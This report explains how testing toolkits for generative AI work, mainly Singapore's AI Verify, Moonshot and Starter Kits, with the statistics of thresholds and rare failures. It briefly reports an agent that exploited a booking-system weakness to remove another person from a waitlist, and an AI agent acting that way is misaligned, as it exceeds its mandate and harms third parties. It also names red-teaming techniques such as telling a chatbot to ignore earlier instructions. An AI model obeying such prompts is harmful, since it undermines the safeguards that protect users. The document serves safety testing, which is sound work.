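# Testing toolkits for generative AI: what they can and cannot verify

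## What a testing toolkit is and how governments use it

A testing toolkit for generative AI is published software, usually with written guidance, for running a standard set of tests on an AI system. The software typically sends the system a batch of prompts, scores the replies and produces a report. Governments and industry bodies give these toolkits away, and companies choose whether to use them. Singapore, which started in 2022, has built the most complete collection, and public bodies in Britain and the United States have also released toolkits.

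### Models, applications and tests

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developer usually trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most people use language models only through applications built on them, such as an airport's chatbot or a tool that summarises medical notes.

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the usual parts of an application built on a large language model (LLM). A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, such as to be concise or to avoid certain subjects. An input filter screens what the user types before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the reply before it reaches the user. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation,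 which searches a store of outside documents for passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model.

A good test result for the model is therefore fairly weak evidence of how the application will behave. The developer may have tested the model heavily, but without the instructions, filters and documents that a bank or an airport later adds. Training the model further on the bank's own data can also erode the developer's safeguards, a risk that IMDA tells companies to weigh.

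A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after Singapore's testing software, gives the example of a true-or-false question about whether nasi lemak in Singapore is an Indian rice dish with braised chicken. The answer is false, because it is a Malay dish. In red teaming, people or software probe the system interactively and adjust their prompts according to its answers, looking for failures that a fixed list would miss. Some red teamers play attackers and others play ordinary or confused users. In late 2024, IMDA ran a red-teaming exercise with experts from nine Asian countries, who looked for cultural stereotypes in their own languages and found that these were not uncommon even in everyday use.

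A simple program can mark a true-or-false answer. Free text is harder to mark, so testers often use a judge model, a second language model that scores the answers against written criteria. Before the test, the tester sets a threshold, which is the score a system must reach to pass. IMDA leaves each organisation to choose its own threshold, on the grounds that a medical diagnosis app needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry app.

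People often mention toolkits alongside standards, certificates, audits and laws. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems and contains no test prompts. A certificate is a competent body's formal statement that a product or organisation meets such requirements. An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported judgement. A law can require any of these and penalise companies that don't comply. Officials tend to group all of these except laws under "assurance". *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system or organisation.

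A toolkit is an instrument that an auditor can run, or that a developer can run in private. In practice, the distinction between toolkits and standards is not always clear. IMDA calls its Starter Kit "voluntary guidelines" and also a first step towards codifying standards. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a table that matches Singapore's checks to the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use the toolkit to show that it is in line with the standard, although it does not receive a certificate for doing so.

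### Singapore's toolkits, 2022 to 2026

Singapore's first toolkit, AI Verify, predates ChatGPT. IMDA developed it with the country's data protection commission, and the minister Josephine Teo announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in May 2022. It combines technical tests with process checks. For the technical tests, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the company supplies its model as a file, together with test data, and the software runs black-box tests, which examine the model's inputs and outputs. For the process checks, the company documents how it built and manages the system. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's website from the time of the launch, lists eight principles. All eight had process checks, but only explainability, robustness and fairness had technical tests. The list has since grown to eleven principles,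 according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

AI Verify's technical tests suited models that sort or score things, such as those that decide whether an applicant gets a loan or estimate what a flat will sell for. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), published about half a year after ChatGPT's release, stated that the toolkit "cannot test generative AI/LLMs".

In June 2023, IMDA released AI Verify's code for anyone to use and launched the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary, to develop it. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists seven premier members who guide its strategy: IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. More than 50 general members, including Meta, joined at the start. Several of these companies sell or publish the kind of AI models that the Foundation's later tools test. They bring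 expertise that a small agency would struggle to hire, and they get a say in how others will examine their products.

The Foundation launched Project Moonshot in May 2024 to address the gap in AI Verify. Moonshot is software for testing language models and the applications built on them. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Project Moonshot*, describes ready-made benchmarks with graded scores, manual and automated red teaming, and shareable reports. Users can add their own test prompts, and developers can connect Moonshot to the system that builds their software so that the tests run automatically.

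With software of this sort, a company still has to work out which tests matter for its product and what score is good enough. IMDA's Starter Kit is meant to help with both. It grew out of a pilot in spring 2025, in which specialist firms tested real applications. More than 30 companies took part, and more than 60 commented on a draft of the kit that summer. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026. It covers five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override the application's safeguards. The kit is a written guide, and companies can use the Moonshot software to carry it out.

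At first, the software lacked most of the benchmarks that the guide recommended. Of the ten that IMDA listed in January 2026, two were available in Moonshot and six were still in development, including all those on facts about Singapore and its region. Users had to get the other two elsewhere. IMDA recommended no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as a failure depends so much on the application. Under IMDA's list, a company worried about either risk therefore has to design its own test. The AI Verify Foundation nevertheless describes Moonshot as implementing core benchmarks for all five risks.

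The newest addition is IMDA's second Starter Kit, launched on 14 October 2026. It is for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as browsing, booking or sending messages. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the steps an agent takes as well as the result. IMDA's chief executive cited incidents with agents as reasons for the kit. In one, an agent in Australia that was booking a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. *No single safeguard is sufficient* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that IMDA also presented a cybersecurity taskforce and a scheme to accredit testing firms on the same day.

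### Inspect and Dioptra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most advanced models, released its toolkit Inspect in May 2024, the same month as Moonshot. Inspect is meant for researchers and developers who write their own tests. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, each test combines a dataset of prompts, one or more "solvers" that put the prompts to the model (possibly over many turns, or with tools the model can use), and a scorer, which may be a judge model. AISI uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations of frontier models' capabilities. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and that the evaluator METR built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI still maintains Inspect and issued a new version on 26 September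 2026. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released Dioptra for free download in July 2024. At the time, NIST presented it mainly as a way to measure how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. NIST's *Dioptra* now describes it more broadly, as a platform on which a developer, buyer or auditor can run experiments on a model and save a record so that others can repeat them. The software supports the "Measure" part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations. NIST is still developing it.

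Inspect is mainly for finding out what a model is capable of, and Dioptra for running and recording experiments. Singapore's Starter Kits instead guide companies in checking whether a product is ready to launch.

### What governments hope to gain

First, a toolkit provides a shared method for testing. Without one, each company tests in its own way and describes the results in its own words. According to the OECD article on AI Verify, Singapore also wanted to help firms that sell in several countries reconcile different sets of rules, and to contribute what it learned to international standards.

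A shared method should also produce comparable evidence, but the design only partly achieves this. Two companies can compare scores if they run the same benchmark on similar products and use the same scoring. But each organisation chooses its own risks and thresholds, and often has to write its own prompts, so passing may mean very different things at different companies.

Governments also want a market in which companies can buy tests from specialists, and Singapore is fairly open about building one. The AI Verify Foundation runs a "sandbox" that matches testing firms with companies deploying generative AI, and it is working towards paying part of the testers' fees. One condition will be that the testing takes place in Singapore, which suggests that the scheme serves industrial policy as well as safety. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from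 EDB, the country's economic development agency, quotes the Foundation as wanting a "pipeline of competent testing firms".

Finally, governments hope to build public trust without passing a law. At AI Verify's launch, Teo said that helping businesses to be more open would promote greater public trust in AI. The sandbox shows how light the arrangement is. Regulators may observe, but companies can keep them out, and regulators who attend are not expected to say for certain how they will apply their rules. They may, however, use what they see to shape their own testing requirements, so the voluntary stage could turn out to be preparation for a compulsory one.

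### What "verify" means, and five kinds of claim

In computer science, to verify a program can mean to prove mathematically that it meets its specification on every possible input. None of these toolkits does that for a language model. Verification in AI Verify has a looser meaning. A company states what its system does, tests it, and shows the results next to the statement. The launch announcement, MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), said that AI Verify validates developers' claims, defines no ethical standards, and does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risks or biases or completely safe. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which covers the British government's own systems, says that evaluating AI "isn't about proving it works once", because AI systems behave probabilistically and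 can change over time.

What a toolkit gives, then, is evidence, and how good the evidence is depends on the claim. Suppose that a hospital has a chatbot that advises on how urgently patients need care, and that a tester has sent it 500 prompts. Someone holding the results might want to assert any of the following:

1. This failure exists.
2. Failures on inputs like these are no more frequent than a stated rate.
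3. No such failure exists.
4. The system gives right answers for the right reasons.
5. The organisation did what it says it did.

One transcript is enough to show that a failure exists. If a chatbot told a patient with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday, it can fail that way even if its other 499 answers were good. The tester only needs to be sure that the answer was wrong, which is harder when a judge model did the marking.

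A claim about a rate needs a sample and some statistics, and its scope depends on what "inputs like these" covers. If the hospital's own staff wrote the 500 prompts in tidy sentences, the rate may not hold for a frightened person typing on a phone at night.

This kind of testing cannot prove that no such failure exists. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and the same prompt can get a different answer on another day, so 500 good answers do not rule out a failure. IMDA recommends benchmarks for known risks and warns that they may miss undiscovered attack techniques.

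Testers can't easily tell from a correct answer whether the application reached it for the right reasons. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly even though its search step fetched irrelevant documents. The model presumably learned the answer in training, so the application may answer wrongly when asked about, say, a hospital rule that appears only in the documents. IMDA recommends testing the components as well as the output, which requires access to the application's internals.

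Prompting the chatbot cannot show whether the hospital assessed the risks before launch or assigned a doctor to review complaints. AI Verify uses process checks for such claims, so AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* includes both documentary evidence about the company's processes and the system's test results. A risk assessment on file shows only that somebody wrote one. To find out whether anyone acted on it, an examiner would need to see the logs and talk to the staff.

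## How a toolkit turns a model's answers into a pass or a fail

Suppose a shop in Singapore sells household appliances online and has built a customer chatbot on a commercial language model. The chatbot searches the shop's policy documents to answer questions about deliveries, refunds and warranties, and it can look up a customer's orders. The shop wants to know whether the chatbot is ready to launch, so it follows IMDA's Starter Kit of January 2026 and runs the tests in Moonshot. Much of the outcome depends on choices the shop makes before it sends any prompts.

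### Choosing the risks

IMDA suggests that a company list what people will use the application for, check which of the five risks apply to each use, and then judge which of those are serious. A risk usually counts as serious if a bad answer could damage the company's reputation or get it into legal trouble. Harm to people's safety or life opportunities also counts.

Inaccuracy is probably the shop's main concern, because customers will rely on what the chatbot tells them about refunds. Data leakage matters because the chatbot can read names, addresses and orders. Anyone on the internet can type into it, so adversarial prompts and offensive or otherwise undesirable replies are also concerns. Bias in decisions is less pressing while the chatbot only answers questions, but that would change if the shop let it approve refunds.

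CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, went through this exercise with guidance from IMDA and Deloitte. It picked three of the five risks: wrong emissions figures, attempts to trick the system into reporting zero emissions, and leaks of clients' data. Leaving out the risk of undesirable content seems reasonable for software that reads bills, though IMDA recommends a few simple tests even for risks that a company considers minor. If a company overlooks a risk, it runs no test for it, and the omission doesn't affect its scores on the other tests.

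### Setting the threshold

IMDA tells companies to set their thresholds before testing, so that they can't change them to suit the results. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the shop needs some basis for choosing one.

Sometimes a regulator sets the pass threshold. In US employment practice, the four-fifths rule treats a selection process as possibly biased if one group's success rate is below 80% of the reference group's. If an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from the reference group and 30 of 100 from another, the ratio is 60%, which is below the threshold. The testing firm Asenion applied this rule to interview-scoring software from the Taiwanese startup Mind Interview, keeping the answers the same and varying only the candidates' gender and race.

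No such rule covers an appliance shop's chatbot. For these cases, IMDA suggests comparative thresholds, which require the application to do at least as well as the human staff it replaces, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. The shop could require its chatbot to be as accurate as its telephone staff, if the shop knows how often they make mistakes.

A comparison with other AI systems can set a low bar. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes a leaderboard of models called *Responsible AI Bench*. One of its tests uses 50 adversarial prompts, drawn partly from web forums in Singlish, the local form of English. A judge model labels each reply as reject, reframe or engage, and GovTech counts the first two as refusals. A model that refuses 88% of the prompts ranks in the top third but still engages with about one in eight, so its rank is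 weak evidence that it is safe enough for any particular use.

For the worst outcomes, such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and self-harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", which are thresholds that allow no failures. IMDA says a pass shows that the developer has dealt with the known cases in the benchmark, but that the application may still produce such content in rare cases.

Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government agencies, combines an overall threshold with hard gates. GovTech's *Litmus* describes the service as a proof of concept. According to IMDA, Litmus offers 1,600 prompts in categories such as security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content, and its default threshold is 95% safe responses. A government chatbot tested on all 1,600 prompts could therefore give 80 unsafe answers (5%) and still meet the default threshold.

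The prompts try to provoke bad answers, which most members of the public don't do, so this is less bad than it sounds. IMDA reasons that an application should resist casual attempts to derail it and some cleverer ones, but that perhaps no application can withstand every highly creative attack. Agencies can also adjust the 95%. Whatever the overall score, a single failure needs investigation and a fix if it involves something like harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, so somebody has to read the unsafe answers and decide which are that serious.

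Suppose the shop copies this arrangement. It requires 95% of the chatbot's answers overall to be safe, and the chatbot must never reveal one customer's address to another.

### Connecting the chatbot and running the prompts

AI Verify Foundation's *Components of Moonshot* describes the software's parts. A "connector" lets Moonshot send prompts to the application and record the replies. A "recipe" combines a set of prompts with a scoring method and a grading scale, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes on one theme.

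AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* goes through a run for data disclosure, Moonshot's name for data leakage. The user does the following:

1. Select the application and enter the key that gives Moonshot access to it.
2. Choose the data disclosure cookbook.
3. Enter a second key for the judge model, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o.
4. Name the run, choose how many prompts to send, and start it.
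5. Download the report, or a more detailed file with every prompt, reply and evaluation.

The toolkit's user chooses how many prompts to send, so two companies can report the same grade on the same test even if one sent far more prompts than the other.

The shop would learn only a little from the ready-made tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* covers four of the five risks, leaving out bias. Its hallucination cookbook contains 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and law, plus 276 questions about Singapore. A shop's chatbot should decline most of these. The data disclosure cookbook has 100 prompts from AILuminate, a public benchmark. In a sample prompt for this risk, the user argues that guessing passwords to open protected files must be fine because experts do it. IMDA acknowledges that AILuminate's privacy prompts don't directly test for leaks,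 though they can be indicative.

The shop therefore has to write many of its own prompts. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, although finding rare failures takes far more. To test accuracy, the shop can pair likely questions with correct answers from its policy documents. KnowOrNot, a free GovTech tool, generates such pairs, then removes pieces of the information one at a time to test whether the model still tries to answer.

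To test for leaks, the shop can plant an invented customer record containing a distinctive phrase, known as a canary, and try to get the chatbot to repeat the phrase. To test how the chatbot handles adversarial prompts, the shop can combine its existing questions with known attack techniques, such as role play or telling the chatbot to ignore all earlier instructions.

Software can quickly expand a small set of test questions. Fourtitude, which deploys customer-service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, wrote 68 questions on culture, race, religion and general safety. The testing firm AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts and then applied ten attack techniques. But all of these prompts were based on the original 68 questions, so a sensitive topic that Fourtitude forgot would probably still be missing.

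The shop also needs some harmless questions. In the AI Verify Foundation's data disclosure example, the score is the refusal rate, so a chatbot that refused everything would get full marks even though it would be useless. Researchers have written benchmarks that test for this problem using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One prompt asks how to make your wife "explode with laughter", and the shop might similarly ask how to kill the power to an oven.

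All of this is output testing, in which the tester looks only at what the application produces. Its advantage is that it covers the application's filters, instructions and documents as well as the model. Many academic benchmarks leave out these other components. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper from GovTech, points out that the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 evaluates models on their own. HarmBench also excludes filters from its tests, though it acknowledges that they are important.

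### Scoring the answers

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a toaster, and the correct answer is 14 days. A rule that accepts only "14 days" would mark "two weeks" as wrong. A looser rule counts how many words the reply shares with the reference answer, but it also has trouble with paraphrases. IMDA gives the example of "sofa" and "couch", which don't count as a match.

For longer replies, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. This produces two scores:

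- Precision = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the reply
- Completeness = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the model answer

If a chatbot makes five claims about refunds, four of them accurate, and the model answer contains six, the chatbot's precision is 80% (four of five) and its completeness is about 67% (four of six). IMDA notes that a question-answering application may reasonably favour precision, because the customer can ask a follow-up question.

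Somebody or something still has to decide whether each claim is accurate, or whether a reply is offensive. IMDA compares the options roughly as follows:

| Scorer | Works well for | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Exact answers, phone numbers, planted phrases | Misses paraphrases, odd spellings and implied meaning |
| General-purpose judge model | Large numbers of free-text replies | May give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer replies, or share the weakness under test |
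| Judge model with extra training for one task | Consistent scoring against one safety standard | Costly to build, and may do badly outside that task |
| Human reviewer | Subtle, specialised or high-stakes cases | Slow, expensive and open to personal bias |

Judges can also use very different scales. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested AskMax, the customer-service chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with automated red teaming, and its judge model scored replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. Guardrails AI simulated ordinary customers and used a separate judge for each category of test. It tuned the judges to match criteria it had discussed with the airport's operator, so the operator had a say in what counted as a failure. This is often sensible because the operator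 knows its business best, but it makes the results harder to compare with another company's.

IMDA says that judge models should supplement expert human judgement, not replace it, especially when the stakes are high. It also warns that judge models may not yet be good enough for subjective topics, on which even human reviewers disagree.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge model can make two kinds of error. It can pass an unsafe answer, or it can raise a false alarm about a safe one. The unsafe rate in the report depends on both:

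Observed unsafe rate = true unsafe rate × share of unsafe answers caught + (1 − true unsafe rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 7% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the judge flags 65% of the unsafe answers and 0.3% of the safe ones. The observed rate is then 0.07 × 0.65 + 0.93 × 0.003, or about 4.8%. The shop's threshold allows 5%, so the chatbot passes when it should fail.

In a test with 1,600 prompts, like the full Litmus set, the chatbot would give 112 unsafe answers. The judge would catch about 73 of them and miss 39. It would also flag about four safe answers by mistake, bringing the total flagged to about 77, below the limit of 80.

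The error can also go the other way. If only 3% of answers are unsafe, and a stricter judge catches 90% of those but flags 3% of the safe answers, the observed rate is about 5.6%. The chatbot fails although its true rate is well within the threshold, and more than half of the flagged answers are false alarms.

If the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

True unsafe rate = (observed unsafe rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of unsafe answers caught − false-alarm rate)

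In the first example, this is (4.8% − 0.3%) ÷ (65% − 0.3%), which gives the original 7%. To find the error rates, people have to label a set of answers and compare their labels with the judge's. The set has to include answers that the judge passed, because all 39 misses are among them. A random sample of 100 passed answers would contain only two or three misses, so it may be better to give the judge a separate set of labelled answers with plenty of unsafe ones, as long as those answers resemble the chatbot's own.

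The same errors affect the hard gates. If the chatbot revealed a customer's address once during the test, a judge that catches 65% of unsafe answers would miss it about one time in three, and the shop would then record zero failures. For leaks, the shop can largely avoid this problem by planting canaries, since a text search will find an exact phrase every time it appears.

A company that uses Moonshot's defaults gets little help in estimating these errors. For most of the AILuminate tests, the default judge is Llama-Guard-2-8B, a model Meta trained to classify unsafe text. IMDA says this model misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives considered, but gives no error rates. For data disclosure and prompt attacks, the default is GPT-4o. Both models date from spring 2024. Users can switch to another judge, which may well be more accurate, but scores from before and after the switch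 are not comparable.

### Reading the report

Moonshot converts the score for each test into a grade from A to E, and a single grade can cover a wide range of scores. AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data* includes a sample recipe for toxic language in which lower scores are better and an A covers 0 to 19. If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, as it appears to be, a system could give toxic replies almost one time in five and still get an A.

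In the AI Verify Foundation's worked example for data disclosure, where higher scores are better, 50% earns a C. That would fit bands of the same width, with an A starting at about 80%. If so, a chatbot that scored 90% would get an A from Moonshot but fail the shop's own threshold of 95%. The AI Verify Foundation tells users to use their own judgement about what is acceptable, and that advice also applies to readers who see only the letter.

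The overall score can also hide a concentrated problem. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy may have critical or highly dangerous failures in the remaining 1%. It recommends breaking the results down by topic, prompt type and harm type, and reading the individual failures. When the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot, it found that safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. An average across the two languages would have hidden this. Reading the failures sometimes shows that the judge wrongly failed an acceptable answer.

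The shop should also repeat at least part of the test, because the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the score is 96% on one run and 93% on the next, the first result is not a convincing pass.

At this point, the shop may change its threshold. IMDA allows companies to tighten it if the failures are worse than expected, or to relax it if they are minor or if other safeguards deal with them. If the chatbot scores 94% and most of the failures are mildly rude replies, the shop might decide that 94% is acceptable. IMDA requires evidence and documentation for such a change, and says that companies should not quietly adjust thresholds to achieve a pass. But no outside body has to approve the shop's reasons. A business partner who hears that the chatbot passed would need to ask for the original threshold, the final one and the explanation for any difference.

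### Finding the fault and testing again

Output testing might show that the chatbot gives customers the wrong refund period, but not why. Component testing looks for the cause by checking the application's parts. IMDA compares an application that searches documents to a student in an open-book exam. The student may have turned to the wrong chapter, or found the right chapter and misread it. To tell these errors apart, the shop logs the passages the chatbot retrieved for each question and compares them with those it should have retrieved. If the refund policy is missing from the log, the search needs fixing. If the policy is there and the answer is still wrong, the problem is how the model used it.

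The same check can also catch correct answers that the chatbot gives after retrieving irrelevant documents, which IMDA warns about. The chatbot might answer "14 days" after retrieving only the page on delivery charges, simply because 14 days is a common refund period. The output test marks this as correct, but the chatbot may keep giving the same answer if the shop later extends the period to 30 days.

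Testers can examine filters in a similar way. When an offensive reply gets through, the filter may have failed to recognise it, in which case the shop needs a different or additional filter. Or the filter may have given it a fairly high risk score that fell just below the level for blocking. The shop can then lower that level, but the filter will also block more replies that are harmless. IMDA suggests running the same questions with and without the system prompt to see how much difference it makes.

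Each repair can break something else. A new instruction never to discuss personal data might stop the leaks but also stop the chatbot from telling customers where their own parcels are. IMDA therefore recommends rerunning the full set of tests after a change to the system prompt.

However, if the shop keeps testing on the same prompts and fixing the answers the chatbot got wrong, the score will rise even if the chatbot is no better on other questions. The shop can guard against this by setting some prompts aside and using them only for the final test.

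IMDA describes a test before launch as a snapshot and advises companies to test again at regular intervals and after significant changes, including a change of the underlying model. Litmus can automate some of this by running tests every time a developer changes the code or deploys a new version, according to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*. An outside supplier's unannounced update to the model wouldn't trigger a test, so the shop would also need to run tests on a schedule.

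## How rare a failure a test can rule out

Suppose the shop sends its chatbot 50 prompts that try to extract another customer's address, and the chatbot never reveals one. It has passed the shop's hard gate, but a chatbot that leaks an address on one in every 100 such prompts would also pass about 60% of the time.

### The limit after a clean run

If the chatbot fails on a fraction p of prompts, it gets through any one prompt with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent of each other, the chance of getting through all n prompts is:

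Chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

For a failure rate of 1% and 50 prompts, this is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

If n trials produce no failures, the tester can reject failure rates above p with 95% confidence, where p is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than p, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

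The table applies this to several test sizes. The last column shows how many failures a day the remaining rate would mean for an app with a million daily queries.

| Prompts, all passed | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

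The first two rows show the upper ends of the minimum test sizes IMDA suggests for a narrow topic and a wider one. According to the AI Verify Foundation's main report on the 2025 pilot, most of the testing firms used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. If 300 test cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That may be acceptable if the failures are slightly rude replies, but probably not if they are leaked addresses.

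Much rarer failures would take too many samples to rule out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling becomes computationally infeasible. A tester would need about three billion clean answers to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure.

### IMDA's figure of 10,000 prompts

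IMDA does warn that rare failures require very large tests. In a footnote, it gives the example that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. The formula gives a much larger number:

n = ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

IMDA cites the pilot report for this figure. It comes from a guest blog in that report by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, who doesn't show a calculation. My best guess is that 10,000 is 1 divided by 0.01%, the number of prompts in which a tester should expect one failure on average.

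Under the settled statistical meaning of "confidence", IMDA's footnote is wrong by a factor of nine. However, the 99.99% may just be the success rate that goes with a 0.01% failure rate, in which case Mohiuddin's sentence is loosely worded rather than miscalculated.

The correct number strengthens Mohiuddin and IMDA's point that brute-force testing is impractical. The error would matter to a company that ran 10,000 prompts without a failure and believed it had almost ruled out a 0.01% failure rate. A system with that failure rate would pass such a test 37% of the time, and would fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million daily queries.

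In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That makes an average of one harmful answer a day. Their formula treats this average as the probability of at least one harmful answer in a day, which would make one certain, but the actual probability is about 63%.

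### Error bars when some answers fail

Most tests produce some failures, and the tester then needs a confidence interval, a range that is likely to contain the true rate. IMDA recommends these intervals but gives no formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard one at a time when developers rarely reported uncertainty. For answers that either pass or fail:

Standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of prompts)

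95% interval = score ± 1.96 × standard error

If the shop's chatbot scores 96% on 200 prompts, the interval runs from 93.3% to 98.7%. The shop's threshold is 95%, so the true score could be above or below that. With 1,600 prompts, the same score gives an interval from just over 95% to 97%, which is just above the threshold. Britain's Inspect toolkit has a built-in function for calculating the standard error.

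If the shop required a new version to be at least as safe as the old one, it would need to compare the two. Miller also recommends a method for this, which is to run both versions on the same prompts and analyse the difference on each prompt. The two versions will tend to fail on the same prompts, so much of the noise cancels out.

The formula is unreliable for small tests and near-perfect scores. If the chatbot passes 50 prompts out of 50, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the shop has proved the chatbot perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), as Miller's are, are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. All of IMDA's suggested minimum sizes fall in that range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods and provide free software for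 some of them.

### Test prompts and real use

All these calculations treat the test prompts as a random sample of what users will type. The shop's prompts aren't a random sample, because its staff made them up, so the failure rate in use could be higher or lower than the rate in the test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's failure rate can differ between a test and real use. OpenAI, where the researchers work, keeps sets of difficult prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. On one of these sets, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time, compared with about 0.11% in real conversations. A test can reasonably use harder prompts than real users do, but its failure rate then does not predict how often the model will fail in real use.

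The difficult prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would.

Williams and colleagues tried a more representative sample. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

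A company launching its first chatbot has no such conversations, though the shop could use questions from its emails and phone calls. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data, so outside testers can get a rough estimate.

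Sample size limits even this method. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower. Theirs is higher because they assumed that their audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and allowed for several new kinds at once. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10% by the formula.

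### Related prompts, varying answers and attackers

A tester learns less from ten versions of one question than from ten different questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when each draw had 100 problems from 100 different templates. It rose to 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates, and the usual 95% interval then contained the true score only about half the time.

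A standard formula from survey research converts related prompts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

Equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts from each source, and ρ measures how alike the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Qiu's mathematics test, ρ was about 0.74. Fourtitude's testers expanded 68 questions into 680 prompts, ten per question. If those prompts were as alike as Qiu's variants, they would provide only as much information as about 89 independent prompts. A run with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 3.3%, whereas 680 independent prompts would rule out rates above roughly 0.4%.

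The loss can be much smaller. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04, at which 680 prompts would be about as informative as 500 independent ones. The ρ for a customer chatbot could be anywhere in between, but a tester can estimate it from a pilot test or from earlier systems' results.

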